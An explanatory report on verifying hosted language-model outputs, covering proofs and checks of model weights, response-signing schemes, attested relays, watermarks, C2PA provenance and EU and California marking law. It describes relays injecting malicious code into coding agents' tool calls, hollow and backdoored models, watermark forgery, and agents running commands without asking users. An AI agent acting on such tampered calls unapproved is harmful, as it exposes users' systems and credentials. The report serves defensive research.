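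The tests so far are also small. In a version that gets its randomness from outside the provider, proving a response from a 0.6-billion-weight model with 153 samples took 450 seconds of GPU time. The whole process took about 103 times as long as generating the response, so Song suggests proving only about 1% of responses. A test on a 4-billion-weight model used only six samples. A test on a 30-billion-weight model revealed the pieces of the weights it checked and didn't connect the proof to the final text. The mathematical argument that the faster version hides the weights is still incomplete.

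### Lighter checks for open models

Some clients could download a model's weights but don't have the hardware to run the model. Several methods let them check a provider with much less computation than a full proof requires. These methods don't solve the problem for closed models, because someone on the verifier's side must have the weights.

CommitLLM comes from the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems and the company LambdaClass. The provider returns a short receipt with each response and reveals data from the computation only when challenged (LambdaClass, *CommitLLM*). The verifier then checks this data on an ordinary CPU against the weights and settings the provider committed to.

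In *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026), the provider commits to the model's activations. The verifier picks the layers that matter most to the output, and the provider opens the commitment at the requested points. The commitment fixes the activations but can't show that they came from the right model. *Seal, Then Sample* points out that the record can still contain invalid computation outside the part the verifier checks.

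*SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a statistical test for markets where individuals and small companies rent out computing power. The company that runs the market trains two small networks. The first compresses the model's activations for a prompt into about 4 KB, which the provider sends to the user. The second uses this data to answer a question about the prompt, such as which words it contains. The networks are trained to work only with activations from the right model, so a wrong answer suggests that the provider used a different one.

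A provider that knew the correct answer could defeat the simple version of SVIP 99.9% of the time without running any language model, by searching directly for 4 KB of data that would produce that answer. Sun and colleagues therefore made the answer depend on a secret that the provider doesn't know. As with TOPLOC, a cheaper model could still write the response, because the activations come only from the prompt.

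| Method | What the provider reveals | Reported overhead | Attacks tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommitLLM | A receipt, plus parts of the computation when challenged | 12–14% for recording, and 1.3 milliseconds per token to check a 70-billion-weight model | None reported in the center's announcement |
| TensorCommitments | A commitment, plus selected activations when challenged | 0.97% for the provider and 0.12% for the verifier | Targeted tampering, with up to 48% better robustness than the best earlier method |
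| SVIP | About 4 KB for every prompt | Less than 0.01 seconds per prompt | Six smaller substitute models and forged data |

SVIP wrongly rejected honest providers in about 3.5% of checks and accepted substituted models in less than 3%. A user should therefore judge a provider on many prompts. Sun and colleagues calculate that if both error rates are below 5%, combining 30 independent checks brings each below 1 in 100,000.

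*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) also relies on commitments to a model's internal values. Its method adds 224 bytes to each request. The overhead is at most 2.1% when the server handles 32 requests together, but 18.5% when it handles one.

*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) offers a cryptographic alternative for clients who can use two providers. The client splits the work between two servers and checks the result using information that the model's owner publishes with the weights. For a 70-billion-weight Llama model, the client stores 179 MB instead of 140 GB. Neither server learns the prompt unless the two work together.

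### When the committed weights aren't the advertised model

A zero-knowledge proof shows that an output came from the committed weights, but not that those weights are the advertised model's. Gong and colleagues demonstrate this with what they call a hollow model. The provider declares a large architecture but fills it with a much smaller model and extra weights that don't affect the answers. It can then generate responses with only the computation the smaller model needs and still produce valid proofs for the larger architecture.

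The proof system is working correctly here, because the large model with those weights does give that output. Gong and colleagues found that nobody can distinguish a hollow model from a genuine one from the proofs alone. The same limitation applies if a provider commits to an outdated model or one with a backdoor.

If the weights are public, anyone can compute the commitment from the original files, so Gong and colleagues exclude this case from the attack. If the model is closed, an auditor could vouch for the commitment, as with an attested Merkle root, and also check for layers that do nothing.

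Evaluators who can't see the weights could demand proofs while they test the service, then publish their results with the commitment. A client who later checks a response against the same commitment would know that the results apply to the model that produced the response. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a workshop about AI verification, describes this kind of link between evaluation and deployment as technically feasible and commercially useful. A hollow model's score would reflect its actual performance, so customers who choose by score would have less reason to care about its size. But if the tests miss a backdoor, a proof would confirm only that the service uses the same compromised model.

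Gong and colleagues suggest that behavioral tests and operating data might also expose a provider that greatly exaggerates its model's size, but they didn't evaluate this. Song proposes hiding the architecture and asking users to trust the provider's official commitment instead of a parameter count. This removes the false claim about size but doesn't show how much computation the model needs.

Any of these links between a commitment and a known model has to hold when the commitment changes. FlashProve needs a new commitment after about 16 million requests, and computing it takes 39 minutes. A service that proved a million responses a day would need roughly two new commitments a month, and the provider could switch models each time. The evaluator would have to repeat its tests after every change or get proof that the old and new commitments are to the same weights.

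## Protecting a response between the provider and the client

Even if a provider loads the right weights and computes without errors, a relay that carries the response to the client can change it. Ordinary encryption does not prevent this.

API clients and web browsers normally use TLS (Transport Layer Security), which encrypts traffic and attaches a tag to each piece of data so the receiver can detect any change. But TLS protects only a single connection, and a relay has separate connections to the provider and the client. It decrypts the provider's response to plain text, then encrypts it again for the client. If the relay edits the text before encrypting it again, the client's TLS check still passes, because the relay made the tag. The corrupted files at M.I.T. passed every check between gateways for the same reason.

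Users voluntarily give the relay this position when they enter its address in their software. They do so because a relay offers many models under one account, often at lower prices or in countries that the provider doesn't serve. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter, a large relay service. A custom server address made sense for 25 of them, and 23 of those let users supply their own address or credentials. The share may be lower among other applications, since every application in the sample already used a relay.

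Relays also buy access from other relays. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes a chain of four parties, from a reseller on a Chinese marketplace to the company that runs the model. Each can read and change the whole exchange, but the client chooses only the nearest one and can't see the rest.

### What 428 relays did

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, measured how often relays abuse this access. They bought access to 28 paid relays and collected 400 free ones from public communities. According to Crosley, who worked from the full paper, they ran a coding agent through each relay in an isolated environment and observed the effects of carrying out every tool call that came back, such as a command to run or a package to install. They also let the relays see planted credentials that nobody else had a reason to use.

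| Behavior | Paid relays (28) | Free relays (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Put malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Did so only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Used a planted Amazon cloud credential | 0 | 17 |
| Took money with a planted cryptocurrency key | 0 | 1 |

Nine of 428 is about 2%, but this isn't an estimate for relays in general. The sample came mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities and left out relays that companies run for themselves. One case among 28 is too few to show whether paid relays are safer. The true number in the sample could be higher than nine. One relay worked normally for the first 50 requests, and the tests would have missed any relay that tampers only under conditions they never met.

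An honest operator can also lose control of its relay. In March 2026 attackers got malicious code into LiteLLM, a widely used relay program. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* attributes this to dependency confusion, in which software installs an attacker's package instead of the intended one. Crosley traces it to a stolen publishing credential. Either way, the code could read and change everything that passed through the affected relays.

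### Why agents are at greater risk

A person reading an altered answer may notice that it's wrong, but an agent acts on an altered tool call with whatever permissions its user has given it. Liu and colleagues also set up poorly secured relays as decoys, and these soon became part of chains carrying other people's traffic. They observed 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in 401 of them the agent ran commands without asking the user.

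None of the four agent programs tested, including Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, checked whether a tool call had been altered in transit. Nearly all the altered calls arrived in a form the programs accepted, although a permission prompt could still have stopped them.

Luo and colleagues tested whether a developer would notice one altered code edit. Their relay replaced correct code with a version that worked but was less secure. Of the programming solutions that passed their public tests, 99.7% contained the weakness. On real bug fixes for Django, a framework for building websites, 69.0% of the altered patches failed a hidden security test, compared with 10.5% without tampering. Only 51.7% of the altered patches passed the public tests, so some of the insecure ones failed those tests too.

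A client can look for suspicious tool calls, but it has no original to compare them with. Crosley reports results for two such defenses on artificial examples that Liu and colleagues created. A filter that allowed only listed websites and software packages stopped every simple attack and blocked 1.0% of harmless commands, but an attacker who knew about the filter got past it every time. A program that scored calls for unusual features caught 89% of simple attacks but only about half of the disguised ones.

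Statistical tests of the text don't reliably detect tampering either. Luo and colleagues found that model equality testing flagged only 54.2% of their tampered runs, because most of the text still came from the right model.

Filters are still useful, and it is unsafe to let an agent run commands without approval through a relay the user doesn't control. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* argues that detection alone can't solve the problem and proposes adding existing cryptographic protections in stages.

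### Why a signature over the raw bytes fails

A provider could sign every response, which would expose any change by a relay. However, honest relays also change bytes. Most of these services send data as JSON, a text format made up of named fields. A program that reads a JSON object and writes it out again may change the order of the fields, the spaces or the way it writes a number:

- `{"tool": "run_tests", "limit": 1.0}`
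- `{"limit":1,"tool":"run_tests"}`

Both lines give the same instruction, but their digests differ, so a signature over the first line's bytes will not verify against the second. Users who see such failures every day will probably turn the check off.

Canonical encoding solves this by giving each piece of content one written form. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a way of signing responses that uses a standard called the JSON Canonicalization Scheme. This standard sorts the fields by name, removes optional spaces and writes each number in one way, so both lines above become the second one. The provider signs a digest of the canonical form. The client converts the response it receives to the same form and compares its digest with the signed one. The digests still match if the fields were reordered, but not if `run_tests` was replaced with another command.

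The rules have to cover every case. AEX rejects objects with duplicate field names because two programs could read different values from them. Canonical encoding normally leaves the contents of text fields unchanged, so if an API puts a tool's arguments in a text field as JSON, adding a space to that JSON will break the signature unless the scheme handles the field separately.

By contrast, *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026), an individual proposal to the IETF, has the provider sign the exact bytes it served, after removing any compression. Signing exact bytes avoids the risk that two programs apply canonical rules differently and get different results when checking the same response. However, even a complete response fails the check if a relay reformats it, so AIRP suits relays that forward data unchanged.

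### Signing everything or only what triggers actions

Luo and colleagues sign as little as possible. Their system, sign-c, puts a signing program in front of the provider's model and a small checking program next to the agent. For each response, the provider signs

b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩

Here s identifies the session, t is the turn in the conversation, q is the request, and c is the part of the response that triggers actions. κ converts q and c to canonical form, and H is a hash function. The canonical form of a response contains the tool calls in order, with their names and arguments, and the reason the model stopped. The checking program recomputes b from what it received and passes the tool call to the agent only if the signature is valid for that value. The program also signs outgoing requests so the provider can detect changes to them.

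sign-c rejected every altered response in the researchers' tests. It also accepted all 694 honest responses in one test, but that result is weaker than it sounds. With no failures in 694 trials, the true rate of false rejections could still be as high as 0.4% (at 95% confidence), or about four a day for an agent that makes 1,000 calls. The honest changes consisted only of reordered fields and different spacing on one relay program. The researchers didn't test relays that reassemble streams or translate between providers' formats.

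Protecting a response adds little delay. Signing, checking and optional encryption together took 2.97 milliseconds, or 0.0167% of a typical response time of almost 18 seconds. The same delay would be only 0.6% of a half-second response.

sign-c leaves ordinary prose unsigned. A relay could change a dose in a medical answer, or a sentence telling a developer which files the agent edited, and the check would pass. A service whose users read and rely on the text should therefore sign the whole response. Signing only the actions makes sense for agents behind relays that reformat text, since Luo and colleagues found that including the prose caused false rejections whenever a relay did so. Some agents also run code that appears in the ordinary text, and for them the signed part has to include that text.

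| Scheme | What the provider signs | Harmless changes it allows | What a relay can alter unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRP | The exact bytes or, for a stream, the joined text | Different compression | Parts of a stream that the provider's signing rules leave out |
| AEX | The whole response in canonical form | Field order and spacing | Nothing in the response object |
| sign-c | Tool calls and the stopping reason | Field order, spacing and reformatted prose | All the prose |

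### Checking a stream chunk by chunk

Most services stream a response, sending it in small chunks as the model generates it. Signing each chunk separately isn't enough, because a relay could drop or rearrange chunks and every remaining signature would still be valid. AEX links the chunks in a hash chain. Leaving out some fixed labels, the provider and the client both compute:

- chain₀ = HASH(r ‖ e)
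- Hᵢ = HASH(i ‖ canonical form of chunk i)
- chainᵢ = HASH(chainᵢ₋₁ ‖ Hᵢ)

The value r is the digest of the request the client sent, and e is the digest of the request the provider carried out. They are the same unless someone changed the request with permission. Starting the chain from the request ties the response to it, so a relay can't pass off the answer to one question as the answer to another. The last chunk carries the provider's signature over the final chain value and the number of chunks.

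Suppose a provider sends three chunks, "Take 2 tablets", " a day," and " never with alcohol." The provider signs chain₃ and the chunk count, 3.

| What the relay does | What the client finds |
|---|---|
| Forwards everything | Its own chain₃ and count match the signed ones |
| Deletes " a day," | It numbers the last chunk 2 instead of 3, so its chain value and count are both wrong |
| Swaps the first two chunks | The count is right, but both chunk digests and the final chain value are wrong |
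| Cuts off the last chunk | No signature arrives |
| Cuts off the last chunk and moves its signature to " a day," | Its chain ends at chain₂, but the signature is for chain₃ |

Without the signature, a relay could delete a chunk and send a new chain value. The signature has to come at the end so that the client can detect truncation. After two chunks, the client has computed a valid chain₂ and cannot detect from those chunks that a warning about alcohol was still to come. It can identify the response as incomplete only because the signature is missing. A dropped connection would also leave the signature missing, so the client should report an incomplete response rather than tampering by the relay.

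The client can't tell whether the whole response is genuine until it ends, so AEX lets the provider add signed checkpoints along the way, each covering all the chunks up to that point. If the stream breaks off, the client still knows that everything up to the last checkpoint was genuine. An agent should not carry out a tool call until a checkpoint or the final signature covers it.

AIRP adds a signature at the start of a stream so that the client can check the provider's identity, the model name and the key before showing the first word. This signature contains no text. The final signature covers the joined text of all the chunks, so merging two chunks doesn't have to invalidate it. Flores also requires clients to reject any text that arrives after the final signature. Otherwise, a relay could add a sentence after the client had finished checking, and the client would display it.

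Guan measured typical checking times of 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds in a prototype. All 100 responses in the speed test passed, but they came from a simulated provider on a single computer, so they are weak evidence of how well AEX would work with real relays.

### Recording permitted changes

Some relays change responses for good reasons. A hospital might send all its traffic through its own gateway, which removes patients' names before staff see the text. The provider's signature then no longer matches the text, so the client can't tell this redaction from tampering.

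AEX handles such changes with signed receipts. Let X be the digest of the provider's complete response and Y the digest of the redacted version:

1. The provider signs a statement that it produced X in answer to this request.
2. The gateway removes the names and signs a receipt stating that it turned X into Y under a named policy, such as "remove patient names".
3. The gateway signs the final response, which includes the provider's statement and the receipt.
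4. The client computes Y from the text it received. It checks all the signatures and confirms that the receipts lead from X to Y without a gap.

The client never sees the original, so it can't check what the gateway removed. A gateway that replaced the whole answer could sign the same receipt, and every check would pass. The receipt shows who made a change, but Guan states that it doesn't show that the change was correct or limited to what was necessary. A client should therefore accept receipts only from named parties whose changes it has agreed to. If there is a later dispute, the provider can produce the original and anyone can compare it with X.

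If the gateway rewrites a stream, the client can no longer check it piece by piece. Suppose the provider signs a checkpoint after the tenth chunk, and the gateway has removed a name from the fourth. The client's hash chain differs from the provider's from the fourth chunk onward, so the checkpoint doesn't match what the client received. The gateway can't sign a new checkpoint as the provider, and AEX has no receipt that links part of one stream to part of another. AEX therefore forbids checkpoints in rewritten streams, and the client has to wait until the stream ends before it can trust any of the text. The same applies if the gateway only merges two chunks, because AEX numbers and hashes each chunk.

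Requests need protection too. If a relay replaces the client's question with its own, the provider will sign an answer to the wrong question. Both AEX and AIRP include a digest of the request for this reason. But many relays add instructions or search results with the client's knowledge, so AIRP reports a difference without rejecting the response. AEX lets the client choose which fields must stay the same and which must stay absent, and relays can also sign receipts for changes to the request. A client that runs an agent should be strict about such changes, since an added instruction can change what the agent does.

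### Missing signatures, old responses and wrong keys

A relay's easiest attack is to delete the signature. A client that accepts unsigned responses will then accept the altered text, so it needs a rule, set in advance, that this provider signs every response. In sign-c, the checking program stores that rule with the provider's key. In AIRP, the provider publishes the rule in a public register and in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of domain names. In AEX, the client can mark a signature as required. A relay that cannot forge or remove the signature can still withhold the response, but the user will notice.

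A relay could also save a signed response and deliver it again later. If an agent sends the same request every hour to ask whether a backup is complete, yesterday's "yes" would still have a valid signature and the right request digest. To prevent this, an AIRP client includes a new random number of at least 128 bits in each request, and the provider copies it into the signature. The client has to choose the number because it couldn't tell whether one chosen by the provider was new. AEX supports such a number but doesn't require it, so anyone who sets up AEX should turn it on.

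The client also needs the right public key. AEX signers publish their keys at a fixed address on their own domains. But a relay can also publish a key on its own domain and use it to sign altered responses, so Guan requires clients to decide separately which signers to trust, as with signed models. AIRP clients look up the key of the provider they meant to contact, never that of the provider named in the signature.

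In AIRP, a registrar signs the register of providers and keys. To limit the damage if someone steals the registrar's signing key, each provider can publish a digest of its own keys in DNS. A thief would then also need control of the provider's domain to insert false keys. Copies of the register expire so that clients don't keep trusting a provider that the registrar has removed. Flores recommends that they expire after one hour.

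Providers need to label each key they stop using as either retired or possibly stolen. A retired key's earlier signatures stay valid. If someone may have stolen the key, clients have to reject everything signed with it, including old responses, because a thief can put any date on a signature.

A client whose traffic all goes through the relay can't safely fetch keys over that route, so sign-c delivers the key and the signing rule with the checking program. The client must get that program from somewhere other than the relay, which could otherwise include its own key.

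### What a provider's signature proves, and who signs today

A valid signature shows that the holder of the provider's key sent this response to this request, but not which weights produced it. A provider that runs a cheaper model can sign the answer under the expensive model's name, and the signature will still verify. Evidence about the weights has to come from attestation, a reference copy or a proof of the computation.

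Flores points out that if the provider makes a false claim, the signature still gives the customer lasting evidence of it. If a provider uses one name for several versions of a model, it is claiming only that one of them produced the response. AIRP therefore recommends a separate name for every fixed set of weights.

Liu and colleagues reported that, as of April 2026, no provider enforced cryptographic integrity between the model and the client. To their knowledge, none of the major providers' tool-call interfaces offered signed responses, a finding Crosley quotes in an account he revised in October 2026. AIRP, AEX and sign-c are proposals by researchers or individuals.

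Anthropic's API attaches a value called a signature to thinking blocks, which contain the model's reasoning before its answer. When a client sends a thinking block back in a later request, Anthropic's servers use the signature to confirm that Claude produced the block. This protects Anthropic from altered reasoning, but the client can't use the signature to check a tool call or the final answer.

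Anyone choosing a provider should look in its documentation for a public key and instructions for checking responses. If there are none, the simplest protection is to connect directly to the provider, so that TLS covers the whole path between provider and client.

### Relays that prove what software they run

Some users can't connect directly to the provider, or need the features of a relay. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, which protects these users' traffic without the provider's help. The part of the relay that handles plain text runs in a trusted execution environment, and hardware attestation shows the client which program runs there. The operator's ordinary software still manages accounts and billing but has no access to the plain text.

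A small program on the client's machine checks the relay's attestation and sends the request only if the check passes. The relay then forwards the request and the response byte for byte. It can send them only to addresses built into the attested program, so the relay's operator can't redirect the traffic to its own server.

AEGIS suits streaming agents because the encrypted connection protects each chunk as it arrives, so the agent doesn't have to wait for a final signature. If the operator cuts the stream short, the end-of-response marker never arrives. The operator can still see the length and timing of messages.

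The protected part has 851 lines of code and adds about 6 milliseconds per request. It is short enough for outsiders to review, and Xie and colleagues suggest that users have a coding agent do so. In a small trial with ten planted flaws, one agent found all ten and another found eight, so a single automated review may not be enough.

This design works only if the relay changes nothing, so relays that redact text or translate between formats can't use it as it stands. The prototype runs on Amazon's Nitro system, so it shares that system's vulnerability to Amazon insiders.

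AEGIS also assumes that the provider is honest, and its protection lasts only as long as the connection. The client is left with plain text and no signature from the provider, so it can't later prove to anyone else what the provider sent.

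## Keeping a record of origin with outputs that are copied or edited

A signature on a live response helps only the client that receives it. Other people see the output later, in a forwarded message, a screenshot or an edited document, with no connection to the provider and no copy of the original response. To learn where their copy came from, they need a record that stays with it or one they can look up from the content.

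### Four kinds of record

Signed metadata is a digitally signed statement about the output, usually stored in the same file. A watermark is a pattern the provider builds into the content itself, for example through tiny changes in brightness or word choice.

A fingerprint is a value computed from the content so that similar content gives similar values. One simple method for images shrinks a picture to 9 by 8 gray pixels and records whether the left pixel in each pair of neighbors in a row is brighter, which gives 64 bits. Saving the picture at lower quality changes few of these bits, but cropping it can change many. For text, a program can hash every run of five consecutive words. A 100-word answer has 96 such runs, and changing one word in the middle alters five of them, so 91 still match. The provider has to keep the fingerprints in a database to compare them with those of later copies.

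A provider can also log an ordinary digest of every output. A reader then submits a copy and asks whether the log contains it.

| Record | Exact copy | Cropping or excerpts | Re-encoding or reformatting | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | Survives if the whole file is copied | Digest fails, unless the editing program signs a new record | Digest fails, and software often drops the record | Lost |
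| Watermark | Survives | Survives if enough content remains | Usually survives in images, and text formatting doesn't affect word choices | Weakened or lost |
| Fingerprint | Matches | Partial match at best | Usually matches | Rarely matches |
| Log of digests | Matches | No match, unless the provider logs each part separately | No match, unless a canonical form removes the difference | No match |

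A log takes little storage. At 32 bytes per entry, logging a million responses a day adds up to about 12 GB a year. If the provider publishes the Merkle root of each day's entries, it can't backdate an entry, and a reader can check one without having to trust the provider.

Privacy is harder to protect because short answers are as easy to guess from a bare digest as short system prompts, so the provider would have to restrict lookups or use tags made with a secret key. A match also shows only that the provider sent those words. A student could paste someone else's essay into a chatbot and ask for it back unchanged, which would put a human's text in the log.

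### Why one mark can't show both origin and integrity

Suppose a medical chatbot writes "Take 2 tablets a day" and someone changes the 2 to 20. The altered text no longer matches the original digest, so a reader who has that digest can tell that something changed, but can't tell from the mismatch that the text came from the chatbot. A mark designed to survive small edits would still link the altered text to the chatbot, but because it survives such edits, it can't be used to detect that the dose was changed.

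Better watermarking can't remove this conflict, because a mark can't both survive an edit and be broken by it. A reader who needs to know where a text came from and whether it is complete and unaltered needs two pieces of evidence. The main open standard for signed metadata combines both.

### A C2PA manifest

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a Linux Foundation project, publishes this standard. Version 2.3 of its specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), describes a signed manifest. An image generator would make one as follows:

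1. It writes assertions, which are statements about the file, such as which program created the image.
2. It computes a digest of the file and adds it as another assertion, called the hard binding.
3. It lists the digests of all the assertions in a claim and signs the claim.
4. It puts the manifest into the image file.

Adding the manifest changes the file that the digest is supposed to match, so the hard binding specifies which bytes to skip. In one of C2PA's examples, it skips 4,213 bytes starting at byte 9,960. Because an attacker can change skipped bytes without affecting the digest, the specification lets the generator skip only the manifest and ordinary metadata. The generator must also make sure that nothing in the skipped range could materially change how a program interprets the file.

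A checking program verifies the signature and the signer's certificate, then each assertion, including the digest. C2PA keeps a list of certificate authorities that it trusts to certify hardware and software. The signer of an AI image is therefore probably the image service, and the signature doesn't identify the person who typed the prompt.

The signer doesn't vouch for everything in the file either. The claim separates assertions the signer makes from those the signer only collected, such as a caption a user typed. Under C2PA, the signer also isn't responsible for the accuracy of a GPS location in ordinary metadata outside the manifest, even if the digest covers it.

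### The edit history

If someone crops the image in a program that supports the standard, the program makes a second manifest, where it records that it opened and cropped the image and lists the original as an ingredient. It should also copy the first manifest into the new file. Then it computes a digest of the cropped image and signs with its own key.

Only the latest manifest's digest can match the new file. The reader therefore has to trust the editing program's record of how the two versions are related, much as a client trusts a gateway that signs a receipt saying it removed patients' names. A dishonest program could replace the whole picture and record the change as a crop.

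The history can also have gaps. The specification recommends marking every list of actions as complete or incomplete. A later program may remove some earlier assertions, for example to keep a photographer's location private, but it must record the removal. It must not remove the list of actions or the hard binding.

A program that doesn't support C2PA may leave the old manifest in place after an edit. The digest check then fails, even if the edit was harmless. Other programs delete the manifest, and the reader can't distinguish the image from one that never had a manifest.

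### Recovering a manifest that someone removed

If a file loses its manifest, a reader can use a watermark or fingerprint to find a copy. C2PA calls this kind of link a soft binding. The image generator embeds a watermark containing an identifier, or computes a fingerprint, and records it in the manifest. It also stores a copy of the manifest in a repository that others can search. If a website later re-encodes the picture and drops the metadata, the reader's program can extract the watermark or recompute the fingerprint and use it to look up the manifest.

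The signature on the recovered manifest still verifies, but the hard binding matches only the original file, so it fails for the re-encoded copy. The reader learns which image the copy probably came from, but not whether anyone altered it. If the manifest includes a signed thumbnail, the reader can compare it with the copy. This would reveal an added person, but probably not a changed digit in a table.

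The specification forbids using a soft binding in place of a hard one. Otherwise, an attacker could transfer a watermark from one image to another, and the lookup would return a genuine manifest for the wrong image.

### Support for plain text

A plain text file has no separate place for metadata, so version 2.3, from December 2025, stores the manifest in the text itself as invisible characters called variation selectors. These normally choose between different forms of the character before them. Unicode, the standard for encoding text, has 256 of them, so each possible byte can have its own.

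Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* describes three methods from the newer version 2.4:

- For unstructured text, the program adds the invisible characters to the end.
- For source code and similar files, it puts a visible block in a comment. The block contains the manifest or a link to it.
- For web pages, it puts the manifest or a link in the page's header.

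The invisible version turns each byte of the manifest into a character that takes up three or four bytes. A 4,213-byte manifest would therefore add about 16.6 KB to a 100-word answer of perhaps 600 bytes.

Encypher says the characters survive copying and pasting, but it sells signing services, so an organization should test this in the programs its readers use. The manifest is at the end of the text, so copying only the first paragraph leaves it out. Screenshots and printouts also lose it. If someone pastes two signed answers into one document, the checking program finds two manifests and reports an error.

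A text manifest can detect even one added comma, because its hard binding is a digest of the text. But it is poor at showing origin once the text circulates, because anyone can remove the manifest by deleting the invisible characters that store it or by retyping the words.

### How a statistical text watermark works

A watermark in the choice of words survives retyping. Researchers at the University of Maryland published a well-known version in 2023. Before the model picks each token, the serving program uses a secret key and the previous token to make a new random division of the vocabulary into two halves. It then adds a fixed bonus to the logits of the tokens in one half, so the model picks them more often.

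A reader can't see the pattern, but anyone with the key can recreate the divisions and count. In text written without the key, about half the tokens should be in the favored half by chance. For T tokens, of which g are favored, the test computes

z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

Suppose a 200-token text has 130 favored tokens. Chance alone would give about 100, with a standard deviation of √50 = 7.07:

z = (130 − 100) / 7.07 = 30 / 7.07 = 4.24

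Text without the watermark would score this high about once in 90,000 times. The verifier has to choose a threshold in advance. With a threshold of z = 4, a university that tested 100,000 human-written essays would wrongly flag about three.

The bonus works only when several tokens are plausible. In a quotation or a line of standard code, one token is often so much more likely than the others that the bonus makes no difference. Such text has a weak watermark even before anyone edits it.

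Other designs avoid a fixed bonus. One uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to generate the random noise for sampling, and the test checks for tokens that the noise favored. Google uses a watermark called SynthID in its Gemini models and published details of the text version in 2024.

### What editing does to detection

An edit in the Maryland scheme disturbs two positions, because each token also determines the division for the next one. If someone replaces a share f of the tokens at random, a position keeps its original result only if neither token has changed, which has a probability of (1 − f)². The other positions go back to chance. The table applies this to text that starts with 65% favored tokens, at a threshold of z = 4:

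| Tokens replaced | Expected z, 200 tokens | Detected, 200 tokens | Detected, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.24 | 60% | Nearly 100% |
| 10% | 3.44 | 28% | Nearly 100% |
| 20% | 2.72 | 10% | 98% |
| 30% | 2.08 | 3% | 74% |
| 50% | 1.06 | 0.2% | 5% |

The figures in the table are calculated rather than measured, and they treat positions as independent. Real editors don't choose words at random. An editor who rewrites one paragraph and leaves the next alone does less damage than the calculated figures, because most pairs of tokens in the untouched paragraph survive.

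Detection depends on length as much as on editing. A 50-token excerpt with the same share of favored tokens has an expected z of 2.1, which is too low to distinguish it reliably from ordinary text.

Paraphrasing weakens the mark further, but people tend to keep some of the original phrases. In 2023, the Maryland group reported that after strong human paraphrasing, detection took 800 tokens on average at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. That result is old and applies to particular models and settings. A detection rate for a current service is meaningful only with the text length, the kind of editing and the false-alarm rate, so a buyer should ask for all of them. Translation replaces nearly every token, and this kind of watermark generally doesn't survive it.

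### Forged marks and missing marks

The easiest way to forge an output is to edit a genuine one. Changing "2 tablets" to "20 tablets" in the 200-token answer removes at most two favored tokens, which would lower the count from 130 to 128 and z from 4.24 to 3.96. A detector with a threshold of 3.9 would still attribute the dangerous dose to the provider.

An attacker can also learn the pattern by collecting many responses and counting which words appear unusually often after others. A program can use these counts to estimate the favored halves and write new text that passes the test. Researchers at ETH Zurich reported in 2024 that this attack cost less than $50 and succeeded more than 80% of the time on average against several schemes.

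As with a tag, anyone who holds the secret key can make the mark as well as check it. If the provider keeps the key private and offers a detector, an attacker can keep editing a text until the detector no longer finds the mark. The provider can limit the number of queries, but readers then depend on its service and its answers.

Image marks can mislead even when nobody forges them. To discredit a genuine news photo, someone could ask an AI editor to make a barely visible change. If the editor marks its output, the photo then carries an authentic AI mark even though the event it shows took place. A signed edit history would help because it could show that the image started as a photograph.

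Like a signature on a model, a valid C2PA signature doesn't prove that the signed statements are true. C2PA says its specifications should cover only whether provenance data belongs to the file, has the correct form and is free from tampering, not whether the data is good or bad.

A missing mark is not evidence that a person made the content. The text may be too short for a watermark to be detected, or someone may have paraphrased it or removed the metadata. It may also come from an open model, whose users can switch off the watermark. A missing mark rules out a particular provider only if that provider marks all its outputs and the copy is known to be unedited, but the reader is usually trying to find out whether the copy was edited.

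### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated images, audio, video and text in a machine-readable format. Deployers, who use an AI system professionally, must disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page by the law firm Cobalt. They don't have to label text if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

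The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The Act's introductory recitals mention watermarks, metadata, cryptographic methods, logging and fingerprints as possible techniques. A provider may therefore choose a method that also protects integrity, but it doesn't have to. The word "robust" suggests marks that survive edits, and such marks can't reveal that an output was edited.

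The marking duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems placed on the market on or after that date, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July. The amended text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, gives providers of older systems until 2 December 2026 to comply. The extension covers only marking by providers, so deployers have had to label deepfakes since August.

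A code of practice gives providers and deployers practical steps for meeting these duties. The European Commission's press release *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes the final version, from 10 June, as voluntary. Companies can comply without signing it, but Jones Day, in *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026), expects the code to become an important reference point for demonstrating compliance.

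California's AI Transparency Act is more specific about what a mark must contain. As amended in October 2025, it applies from 2 August 2026 to providers whose systems have more than a million monthly users. These providers must put a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images, video and audio. The disclosure must give the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. Providers must also offer users a visible label and a free detection tool. The marking rules don't cover text, including chatbots' written answers.

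| Rule | What it requires | Does it require evidence of integrity? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Article 50, providers | A machine-readable mark on images, audio, video and text | No |
| EU Article 50, deployers | Disclosure of deepfakes and some published text | No |
| EU code of practice | Nothing, unless a company signs it | It creates no legal duty |
| California, large providers | Hidden origin data in images, video and audio | No |
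| California, large online platforms, from 2027 | Showing provenance data and not knowingly removing it | No, but it preserves evidence that already exists |

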